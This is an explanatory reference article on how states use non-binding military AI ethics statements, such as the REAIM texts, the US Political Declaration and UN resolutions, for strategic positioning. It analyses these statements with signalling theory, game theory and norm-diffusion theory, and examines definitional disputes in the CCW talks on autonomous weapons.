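# How states use military AI ethics statements as strategic positioning

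## What the statements are and what they bind states to

Military AI ethics statements are public, non-binding texts in which governments set out how their armed forces will or should use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments issue some alone, as position papers, and agree on others at summits or at the United Nations. The statements cover weapons that pick their own targets and software that helps officers decide what to attack, and some also cover the use of AI in payroll and promotions. Most joint statements date from 2023 or later.

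Support for military AI ethics statements has shifted quickly. In February 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, the outcome text of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by the Netherlands in The Hague. Only the United States endorsed the text of the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. Neither country endorsed the text of the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. An endorsement is a state's public support for a political document and creates no legal duty, so legal obligation does not explain why both governments endorsed the 2023 text or why both declined to endorse the 2026 one.

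### Who writes each text and who can join

A government can publish a national position paper or send it to a UN body without anyone else's agreement, and can revise it whenever it likes. Many governments have not yet written one on military AI as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) counted 31 member states that sent the UN Secretary-General their views for a 2025 report on the subject, compared with 73 states for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Internal military orders are similar to these papers. The best known, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the department's own staff. The department can rewrite it without asking any other state, as it did in January 2023.

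The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy began as an American text. Steene and Jenks (2023), in an article of the same name, credit officials in the US defence and state departments, along with allies and partners. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, worked on the Declaration himself. The United States unveiled it at the Hague summit in February 2023, and the final text dates from 9 November that year. Only states endorse it, and each decides for itself whether to add its name. There is no vote, so no opponent can block it. The United States has since suspended the process, according to *AI in the Military Domain*, a mid-2026 analysis from Just Security.

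REAIM texts come out of summits. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first, with South Korea as co-host, and some 2,000 delegates attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Government representatives agreed the text, but anyone may support it except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Governments can also sign after a summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported 35 signatories at A Coruña, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

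Any UN member can sponsor a General Assembly resolution. The sponsor drafts the text and gathers co-sponsors. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on it in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. A majority is enough, so no single state can block it. Austria leads a series of resolutions on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the UN's usual term for autonomous weapons, while the Netherlands and South Korea lead a newer series on military AI more broadly. The First Committee backed the latest text on autonomous weapons in October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

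The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are separate from all of these. The CCW is a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols already restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and decides by consensus, so any one party can block a result. The talks could produce a new protocol, which would bind the states that ratified it. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the parties settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Diplomats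 fought over the verb because "negotiate" would have pointed more firmly towards a treaty.

The table sets out the main texts in order; the dates of the General Assembly resolutions up to 2025 follow Bruun and colleagues.

| Date | Text | Who issued or adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems | US Department of Defense, for its own staff |
| Apr 2018 | Position paper on lethal autonomous weapons | China, to the CCW expert group |
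| 2019 | Guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons | CCW expert group, by consensus |
| Dec 2021 | Position paper on regulating military AI | China, to the CCW review conference |
| Jan 2023 | Directive 3000.09, revised | US Department of Defense |
| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Participants in the Hague summit |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration, final text | United States and endorsing states |
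| Dec 2023 | Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | General Assembly; Austria sponsoring |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Endorsing states, Seoul summit |
| Dec 2024 | Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | General Assembly; Austria sponsoring |
| Dec 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | General Assembly; Netherlands and South Korea sponsoring |
| Feb 2025 | Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons | Endorsing states, Paris AI summit |
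| Dec 2025 | Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | General Assembly; Austria sponsoring |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | General Assembly; Netherlands and South Korea sponsoring |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action | Endorsing states, A Coruña summit |
| Oct 2026 | New resolution on autonomous weapons | First Committee of the General Assembly |
| Nov 2026 | Mandate to draft an instrument in 2027–28 | CCW review conference, by consensus |

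### What binds a state and what does not

A treaty is a written agreement that states conclude under international law. It binds each state that consents to it, usually by ratification, and a state that breaks it violates international law. A political commitment may use the same vocabulary and ceremony, but the states that make it do not intend it to have legal force. If one of them breaks the commitment, the others can complain, publicise the breach or withdraw cooperation, but they have no legal claim.

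Except on the UN's budget and internal business, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that do not bind member states, even those that voted for them. They can still start work within the UN. The Assembly used Resolution 79/239 to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views on military AI, and Resolution 80/58 to convene three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States broke no rule by staying away from those talks.

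Governments take some care to keep their statements from becoming legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests through public statements by its president and ministers, because those statements showed an intention to be bound. A government that wants to talk about its weapons without that risk has to make clear that it does not intend to be bound. US officials did this by calling the Political Declaration a set of "non-legally binding guidelines". In the copy of the text in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), the endorsing states write that they "will" implement its measures. This sounds like an obligation, but Steene and Jenks are clear that the Declaration neither changes existing legal duties nor adds any. The participants in REAIM (2023) hardly needed a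 disclaimer, because in most of the Call to Action they "recognise", "note", "encourage" and "invite". At the end they invite all stakeholders worldwide to join, including companies and think tanks, which could not become parties to an arms treaty.

Non-binding texts can eventually affect law. Customary international law develops from what states do and what they accept as law, and lawyers cite declarations and resolutions as evidence of that acceptance. A government therefore has a reason to refuse a non-binding text now if it expects others to cite the text against it years later.

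International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is already binding and governs how the parties to a war may fight. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not launch attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. As Steene and Jenks point out, the fundamental principles are customary law and apply to all states, regardless of what a state has endorsed. States also have treaty duties, which vary from state to state, so the Declaration uses the phrase "applicable international law".

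*Pathways to Action*, the outcome text of REAIM (2026), calls for compliance with international law, which states already owe. Restating this obligation makes it harder to argue that a new technology falls outside old rules, but it leaves open what those rules require of a machine, and governments disagree on that. At the November 2026 conference, Russia contended that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous technologies, while most participating governments, JURIST reported, maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

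### Autonomous weapons, decision support and legal review

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone might patrol an area, recognise a radar station and dive into it without an operator's approval. A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a human, who then decides. For example, software might rank buildings as likely command posts for an officer to accept or reject.

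A human decision formally separates software that recommends targets from autonomous weapons, but in practice that decision can be cursory. People tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations and agree by reflex, a habit known as automation bias. An officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each may exercise little more judgement than someone who launches an autonomous drone, yet a rule confined to autonomous weapons would not cover the officer's software.

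The forums differ in which systems they cover. The CCW experts work only on autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks explain includes weapons, decision support at every level, intelligence systems and even personnel management. The 2026 REAIM text has a paragraph on decision support, under which such systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". If the CCW talks produce a binding protocol, it will probably not cover decision support, leaving only general humanitarian law and non-binding statements to apply to those systems.

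Nearly all of these discussions mention the weapons legal review, a state's own check, before it fields a new weapon, that the weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

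This procedure is hard to apply to AI. Engineers may retrain software after fielding, and the new version may behave differently from the one the lawyers approved. Lawyers also dispute whether a decision-support tool counts as a "means or method of warfare". The ethics statements do not resolve either problem. The Political Declaration lists legal reviews as one example of the "appropriate steps" a state should take, and the 2026 REAIM text calls for reviews only within each state's existing obligations and national procedures. A state that is not party to the 1977 protocol could endorse both without taking on any new duty to conduct reviews.

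### Restraint or competition over norms

There are two broad explanations for why governments put effort into such texts. The first is restraint. A government gives up a military option, or accepts limits on it, because it fears accidents, escalation or harm to civilians and hopes that others will hold back too. The second is norm competition, in which governments compete over whose standards, definitions and forums become accepted. Each wants international rules to resemble its own practice, or to constrain its rivals more than itself.

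The Hague summit fits either account. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that the United States and China both signed the Call to Action, but that the United States put forward its own framework and China recommended working through the UN. Perhaps both governments saw a common danger and took a modest first step. Or perhaps each signed a harmless text to stay in the discussions, then steered them towards a venue that suited it. Washington would have preferred a group of states gathered around an American draft, and Beijing a forum whose membership Washington could not choose.

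A single statement can promote responsible use and serve a state's own interests. US officials listed "strong and transparent norms" among the aims of the Political Declaration, along with preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly. A defence ministry that tests and reviews its systems may sincerely want others to do the same, and it also benefits if the international standard matches its existing practice. At a 2023 summit on the responsible use of military AI, Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister and one of the hosts, called AI "of crucial importance to the armed forces of the future". There is no reason to doubt that she meant both that AI was important and that it should be used responsibly.

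Supporters of a treaty deserve the same scrutiny. China publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but according to Just Security, it is likely to be wary of moving quickly on anything that would constrain its present military advantages. A country with no autonomous weapons programme may sincerely want a ban, but its demand alone cannot prove this, because it would give up little under a ban that constrains countries with such programmes.

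China and the United States both declined to endorse the A Coruña statement, quite possibly for different reasons. RSIS treats endorsement as a measure of how far states support limits on military AI, but China's refusal is hard to interpret that way. Two months before the summit, China voted for Resolution 80/58, which covers the same subject and came from the two countries that began REAIM. In June 2026 it attended the Geneva talks and supported a new UN process. That looks more like a preference about forums than a loss of interest in the subject. The United States voted against the resolution, arguing that it would violate national sovereignty for the UN to determine the future of AI, but it has not rejected REAIM in the same way.

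## When a promise tells other states something

A signature on a military AI ethics statement gives other governments evidence of restraint only if states that intend restraint are more likely to sign than states that do not. Signalling theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, deals with this problem. It covers situations in which a receiver has to infer something only the sender knows, such as the sender's intentions, from what the sender says and does.

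### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who reports on a fact that lies on a scale, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for any report, and the receiver cannot check it. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the scale into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the fact.

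Suppose a government's willingness to limit its weapons lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and other governments want to trust it exactly that much. The government wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves. It can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would inflate the figure and the others would discount it. But it can credibly say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. Other governments respond to "low" with trust of 0.15 and to "high" with trust of 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A government at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, halfway between those responses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Governments below the line do better with "low", and those above it do better with "high". If the government wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, the others could learn nothing from any message it sent.

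Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under certain assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a costless message can reveal everything between parties with identical interests, and nothing useful between parties with directly opposed interests. An ally may therefore learn something from a position paper that a rival is right to ignore. Vague wording doesn't prove bad faith, because a government with a modest motive to exaggerate may be unable to say anything more precise and still be believed.

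Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, builds on earlier work showing that costless messages about several issues can carry information when messages about one issue cannot. For example, a government that says it cares more about limiting autonomous weapons than about limiting targeting software weakens its bargaining position on the software, so it has less reason to exaggerate. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, found that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even if one side is strictly better informed. This is a point in favour of repeated summits and expert meetings, although it does not guarantee that any particular series of talks will achieve more.

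Few government statements have no consequences at all for the government that makes them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and the disclosure of verifiable information at the other. Between them are statements that a government could make falsely, but would suffer some harm for doing so.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is easier for a state that intends restraint than for one that does not. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send one. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political penalties they will suffer if they do not follow through on a commitment, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Both methods can reveal what a state already intends, but only tying hands can also change what it does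 later, because breaking the promise would now bring greater political penalties.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more mechanisms by separating when a state incurs a cost from whether that cost depends on its conduct. A state incurs instalment costs in the future, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs up front but recovers some of them if it keeps its word. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief.

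| Mechanism | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state pays nothing | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | The state recovers part of the cost | More interpretable models, work on standards |

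Policy statements and votes, which CSET gives as examples of tying hands, tie a government's hands only if voters, allies or rivals would punish it for a breach. Otherwise, a statement is cheap talk. Low costs may not help much either. In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

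The condition for an informative signature is simple to write down. Let *b* be the benefit of signing, such as a better reputation or influence over the next text. Let *r* be the cost of signing for a state that intends restraint, and *n* the cost for a state that does not. The signature separates the two when

*r* < *b* < *n*.

A state that already planned to accept the limits gives up little by signing, so it signs. An unrestrained state stays away because it would have to give up something it wanted or risk being caught breaking the promise.

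Suppose signing brings each state a benefit *b* of 10, and costs the restrained state *r* = 2 and the other state *n* = 4. Both sign, so a signature doesn't show which state is restrained, even though it costs one of them twice as much. If a new requirement, perhaps an expensive testing programme, costs every signatory another 7, the costs rise to 9 and 11, and only the restrained state signs. If *r* and *n* were equal, any flat charge would keep out both states or neither.

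This assumes that both states gain equally from signing, which may be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which AI gives the United States overwhelming power, and asks how the country could assure rivals that it would not threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more from such an assurance than a restrained one, because if its rivals refrained from a preventive attack, it could later dominate them. It would therefore be willing to pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would pay. If the unrestrained state in the example above gained 15 from signing while the restrained state still gained 10, a flat charge would have to exceed 11 to deter the unrestrained state, but any charge above 8 would deter the restrained one.

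Overwhelming power is an extreme case, but a milder version of the problem could arise with today's weapons. If a state plans to field autonomous weapons before its rivals do, it benefits from a shared declaration that slows them down, so it might willingly pay for conferences and even some inspections.

A single act can both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money whether or not war comes, and makes victory more likely if it does. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects together and found that states can sometimes bluff, contrary to models that contain only one of them. A costly act is therefore better evidence than a free one, but it does not rule out deception.

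### What a signature and a refusal reveal

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. Suppose observers think there is a 0.30 chance that a given state intends restraint. States that do so sign with probability 0.95, and other states sign with probability 0.80. These numbers are illustrative. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 intend restraint and 285 of them sign. Of the other 700, 560 sign. The chance that a signatory intends restraint is

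285 / (285 + 560) = 0.34.

The signature has moved the estimate by four percentage points. If the other states sign with a probability of only 0.20, 140 of them sign, and the estimate rises to 285 / 425, or 0.67. The restrained states behave the same way in both cases, so the signature is stronger evidence in the second because fewer of the other states sign.

Observers can also learn from a refusal. In the first case, 15 restrained states and 140 others refuse, so the chance that a refuser intends restraint falls to 15 / 155, or about 0.10. When nearly everyone signs, observers can therefore learn much more from a refusal than from a signature.

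| Restrained states sign | Other states sign | Chance of restraint after a signature | Chance of restraint after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The last row covers a text that many states dislike for reasons unrelated to restraint, such as its sponsor or the forum. A signature has about the same value as in the first row, but a refusal now lowers the estimate only slightly. The A Coruña summit may be an example. Attendees told Reuters, in the report that Dawn carried, that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, an adviser on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, a reason that bears more closely on restraint.

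*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that wants to show its resolve to fight and can commit in advance to a rule for when it will take a costly action. Under some conditions, not taking the action can then indicate greater resolve. Similarly, a government with a long record of restraint might feel no need to sign an ethics statement, but observers could distinguish its silence from that of other governments only if they knew beforehand that this was how it behaved.

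### The prisoner's dilemma of mutual restraint

Even a believable statement of intentions may not produce restraint. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to adversaries. In the table, two states each decide whether to hold back a risky military AI system or deploy it. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

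| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. Deploying is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy and get 1, though each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promises made beforehand do not help, because a state that fully believed its rival's promise would still deploy.

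Brekelmans's description also fits a more hopeful game, which game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose deploying alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the system is accident-prone or would provoke a crisis. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and deploys only if it fears the other will. A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the chance that B holds back. A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from deploying, so it should hold back when *p* is above 0.5. If A uses the chance that B intends restraint as *p*, a signature that raises it to 0.67 is enough for A to hold back, but one that raises it only to 0.34 is not.

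Repeating the original prisoner's dilemma can give states a reason to hold back. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each will deploy permanently once the other has done so. A state that deploys first gains 1 that year and loses 2 in every later year. Holding back is worthwhile if each state values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. This works only if each state notices when the other deploys, which is harder with software than with missiles.

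The game governments are in probably depends on the system. Many governments may see software that could trigger accidental escalation as dangerous to everyone, as in the assurance game. A targeting system that works well and gives its owner a lasting advantage looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Statements alone have a better chance of supporting restraint on the software that risks escalation than on the targeting system.

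### How cheap statements can still matter

A government may give up nothing when it makes a promise but still have reason to keep it, if voters, legislators or allies would punish a breach. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that such punishment, known as audience costs, can make assurances credible. But they are doubtful about promises to rivals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking one, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still needs something from them. Military AI is also technical and often secret, so the audience may never learn of a breach.

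Reiter (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, that states avoid tying their hands at all. He argues, focusing on the Cold War, that leaders prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Ethics statements are mostly promises to be careful rather than promises to fight, but a defence ministry may be just as reluctant to give up an option it might need. If so, governments will favour texts that keep their options open, and audiences will struggle to identify a breach.

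A state can instead signal its intentions by spending money up front. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* compares this with audience costs, the punishment leaders face for breaking a public promise, in a model where the state can commit in advance to how it will spend. Spending works better unless audience costs can be made large enough. The model concerns deterrence, so it applies to restraint only by analogy. But if few people would punish a broken promise on military AI, a government trying to reassure its rivals may do better to pay for something they can see than to issue another declaration.

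Statements can also spread a norm, which *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In the life cycle it describes, campaigners or governments first persuade some states to adopt the norm. After a tipping point, others follow because they want to conform or to gain legitimacy or esteem. Eventually most states take the norm for granted. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, then spread to some 48 more in the next twenty years. A state that signs a statement for show may therefore help create a standard that later constrains it.

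Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it, which would be 65 of the 193 UN members. The A Coruña text falls short, with 45 signatories, 35 of which signed at the summit. The latest resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour, far more than the threshold, but voting for a resolution may be much less than adopting a norm. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim would suffer without that state. France and Britain were critical to the campaign against landmines because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Not every critical state had to agree, since the norm spread even though the United States rejected the treaty.

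Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and in 1998 scholars had no theory to explain or predict tipping. Their main examples are successes, which makes the process look more reliable than it is. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour. They inferred a norm against landmines because the United States felt compelled to explain its continued use of them in South Korea. By that standard, a government that explains why its autonomous weapon is an exception provides evidence of a norm even as it deploys the weapon. The norm that spreads may also be weak. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that actors promote norms strategically, so diffusion is compatible with both restraint and norm competition.

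Entrapment works by making it embarrassing for a state to go back on what it has said. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig explains why the European Union opened membership talks with countries in central and eastern Europe although most of its members had been reluctant. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. The others feared competition for trade and subsidies, or a shift of influence towards Germany. But they had long described European integration as a project for all of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted this back at them, and the reluctant governments could not openly refuse without looking like hypocrites. They agreed to small steps that committed them to little at the time, and each step made the next one harder to oppose.

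The supporters could succeed even with selfish motives. By Schimmelfennig's account, Britain seems to have backed enlargement because it hoped a wider union would be a looser one. A state could likewise quote a rival's ethics statement against it for entirely selfish reasons and still bring about some restraint. For example, China could quote American promises about human judgement, and the United States could quote China's calls for a treaty.

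It is much less certain that this would work. Schimmelfennig's mechanism requires governments that belong to a community, care about their standing in it and have already declared support for its standards. The United States, China and Russia share no community resembling the European Union. Clear standards also make evasion harder, but military AI statements are easy to reinterpret. Entrapment also silences opponents without changing their interests. The reluctant European governments stopped contesting enlargement in principle but fought hard over minor trade concessions, where the costs were immediate.

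Scholars disagree about how far rhetorical entrapment still applies even in Europe. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* finds that it deepens the commitment of those already inclined to support enlargement but does not convert sceptics. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) debates whether established theories, including Schimmelfennig's, still explain enlargement after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For military AI, entrapment is most plausible among allies who value one another's good opinion and least plausible between rivals.

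### Five tests for a statement

The five tests below are this reference's own, based on the theories above. Each checks for a reason why a state with no intention of restraint would hesitate to make the statement. In the Bayesian example, such a reason would lower the signing rate of unrestrained states from 0.80 towards 0.20. The results do not add up to a score, because a serious failure on one test can undo success on the others. For example, a precise and burdensome promise does little to reassure a rival that cannot see whether the state keeps it.

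A promise is specific if a reader can tell which conduct would break it. "A human will approve each strike on a person" is much more specific than "we will use AI responsibly," which excludes almost nothing. Without a clear standard, audiences cannot identify a breach and rivals cannot shame anyone for it. But a government can promise very precisely to give up something it does not want, such as a weapon its engineers have already abandoned. A sincere government may also stay vague because it does not yet know how a new technology will behave, or because rivals would not believe anything more exact.

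A statement passes the cost test if it would burden a state that plans to ignore it more than one that plans to comply. The total amount spent is a poor guide. For example, a large testing centre is expensive, but an ambitious military would build one anyway because it produces better weapons. The test can also be unfair to states with no autonomous weapons programme, which may sincerely support a ban even though they would give up almost nothing.

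A promise meets the observability test only if outsiders could see whether the state keeps it. They can easily see whether a state has published a policy, but usually not how long an officer spends reviewing a target. States may therefore be tempted to promise visible steps and omit important ones that are harder to see. Differences in observability also distort comparisons between countries. A state with a free press and an active legislature will probably have more of its failures exposed than a secretive one, so it may look worse even if it behaves better.

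Domestic embedding covers the laws, orders, budgets and training that put a promise into practice in the armed forces. It matters partly because new leaders bring new aims and existing leaders change their minds, whereas standard signalling models assume that a state's intentions are fixed. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A law that a successor would have to repeal offers more protection against such changes than a minister's speech. The test can mislead when the domestic rule came first, because the international statement may have advertised an existing policy without adding any restraint. A thoroughly embedded rule can also permit nearly everything, and an internal directive may be as easy to rewrite as a speech.

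The last test is whether a state keeps the same position across forums and changes of government. A state that accepts a limit at a summit but rejects it at the UN gives others reason to doubt its promise, and a promise is more credible once it has survived a change of government. But some inconsistency comes from disputes over who should host the talks, or from disagreements between ministries, and has little to do with the weapons. A government may also change its position because it has learned something. And a state can easily be consistent by repeating a phrase that doesn't constrain it.

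## How definitions and qualifiers leave states free to act

A government can promise to give up autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it wants if it defines "autonomous weapons" narrowly enough. It can also promise to take precautions but add a qualifier that lets it decide when they apply. Narrow definitions and qualifiers like this are common in military AI texts, sometimes for legitimate legal reasons.

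### China's five criteria

In its April 2018 position paper for the CCW experts, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. In a 2022 paper it used the same five to describe autonomous weapons it called "unacceptable". They are:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
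4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China wrote that these weapons "should include but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and perhaps others.

A drone that patrols a city unsupervised, attacks anyone it detects, retrains itself in ways its makers did not foresee, and cannot be recalled would meet all five criteria. If its makers added a radio switch that could recall it, it would meet only four and fall outside the definition, even if no one ever used the switch. Removing any of the other characteristics would have the same effect.

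| Missing characteristic | A weapon that would escape the definition |
|---|---|
| Lethality | A drone whose charge can maim people but is too small to kill them |
| Autonomy | A drone that needs one human confirmation at some stage of its mission |
| Impossibility of termination | A drone with a recall switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | A drone that attacks only people it classifies as soldiers |
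| Evolution | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

An army would normally want the features that exempt a weapon from China's definition. A drone that its owner cannot recall, and that attacks regardless of target, endangers the owner's own troops. Using it would also already be illegal, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. China's definition is fairly specific, but a ban based on it would place almost no limits on an ambitious military.

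China's 2022 paper also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with humanitarian law. Many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable by China's standard, such as a drone that nobody can recall but whose software stays fixed.

A narrow weapons ban can protect useful technology, but it restricts armies only if it covers a weapon that some of them want. China argued in 2018 that states should not prejudge the outcome of the discussions in ways that might impede AI technology. The CCW's successful 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use laser rangefinders. That ban removed a real option because some armies were developing blinding lasers at the time, but it is hard to name an army that wants a weapon with all five of China's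 characteristics.

### "Lethal" and "identify"

The CCW experts have spent years debating similar questions, often arguing over a single word. One dispute was whether to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, on the grounds that it is in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or damage objects. For example, an autonomous drone that attacks only electrical substations might not count as lethal, even though cutting a hospital's power can kill patients.

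The procedural argument for "lethal" has some merit, since a group that works by consensus cannot easily exceed its mandate. The word also benefits states with advanced weapons programmes, because it keeps more of their systems out of the discussion. The United States and China took the same side in this dispute, so their rivalry does not explain it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, suggested that states could keep the word "lethal" and add a sentence limiting its effect. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can be used without loss of life, such as to destroy objects or cause injury.

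The second dispute was over which tasks a weapon must perform by itself. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. They argued that an attacker must identify a target before it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, as humanitarian law requires. They also warned that without "identify" the talks could extend to guided missiles, which they considered outside the mandate. Most other states, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the scope too far.

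Suppose an intelligence unit identifies twenty vehicles as hostile, and a drone then chooses which of them to strike. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the shorter formula, which US Directive 3000.09 uses, because it selects and engages targets. The longer formula also includes identifying targets, so the drone's owner could argue that it does not count because the intelligence unit did the identifying. A state could exploit this by moving identification into separate software. The December draft partly closes that gap by describing an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, although states could still disagree about how closely the parts must work together.

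*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar weakness in the US military's working definition, which centres on the weapon that delivers the force. It argues that the definition should also cover the software that selects targets and directs force, because that is where the lethal decision is made.

Bruun and colleagues trace these technical disagreements to states' vested interests in how broad the group's work should be. That seems right, but a state's military strength does not reliably predict its position. Britain has a capable military but favoured the broader wording on identification.

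### Three formulas for human control

States have argued longest about what people must do when a machine uses force. "Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of the three main formulas. Some states, including the 14 mostly Latin American sponsors of a 2023 draft protocol, say humanitarian law requires it. Bruun and colleagues think this view implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Such a standard would probably rule out a drone that searches for targets for hours beyond radio contact. But "meaningful" is vague too, and a government could claim that an officer's brief glance at a screen was enough.

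The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in Directive 3000.09. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW experts, it said that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every context, and that judgment does not require manual control. On this view, an officer could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a drone, then leave it to find its own targets. The phrase includes no general duty to supervise the weapon after launch.

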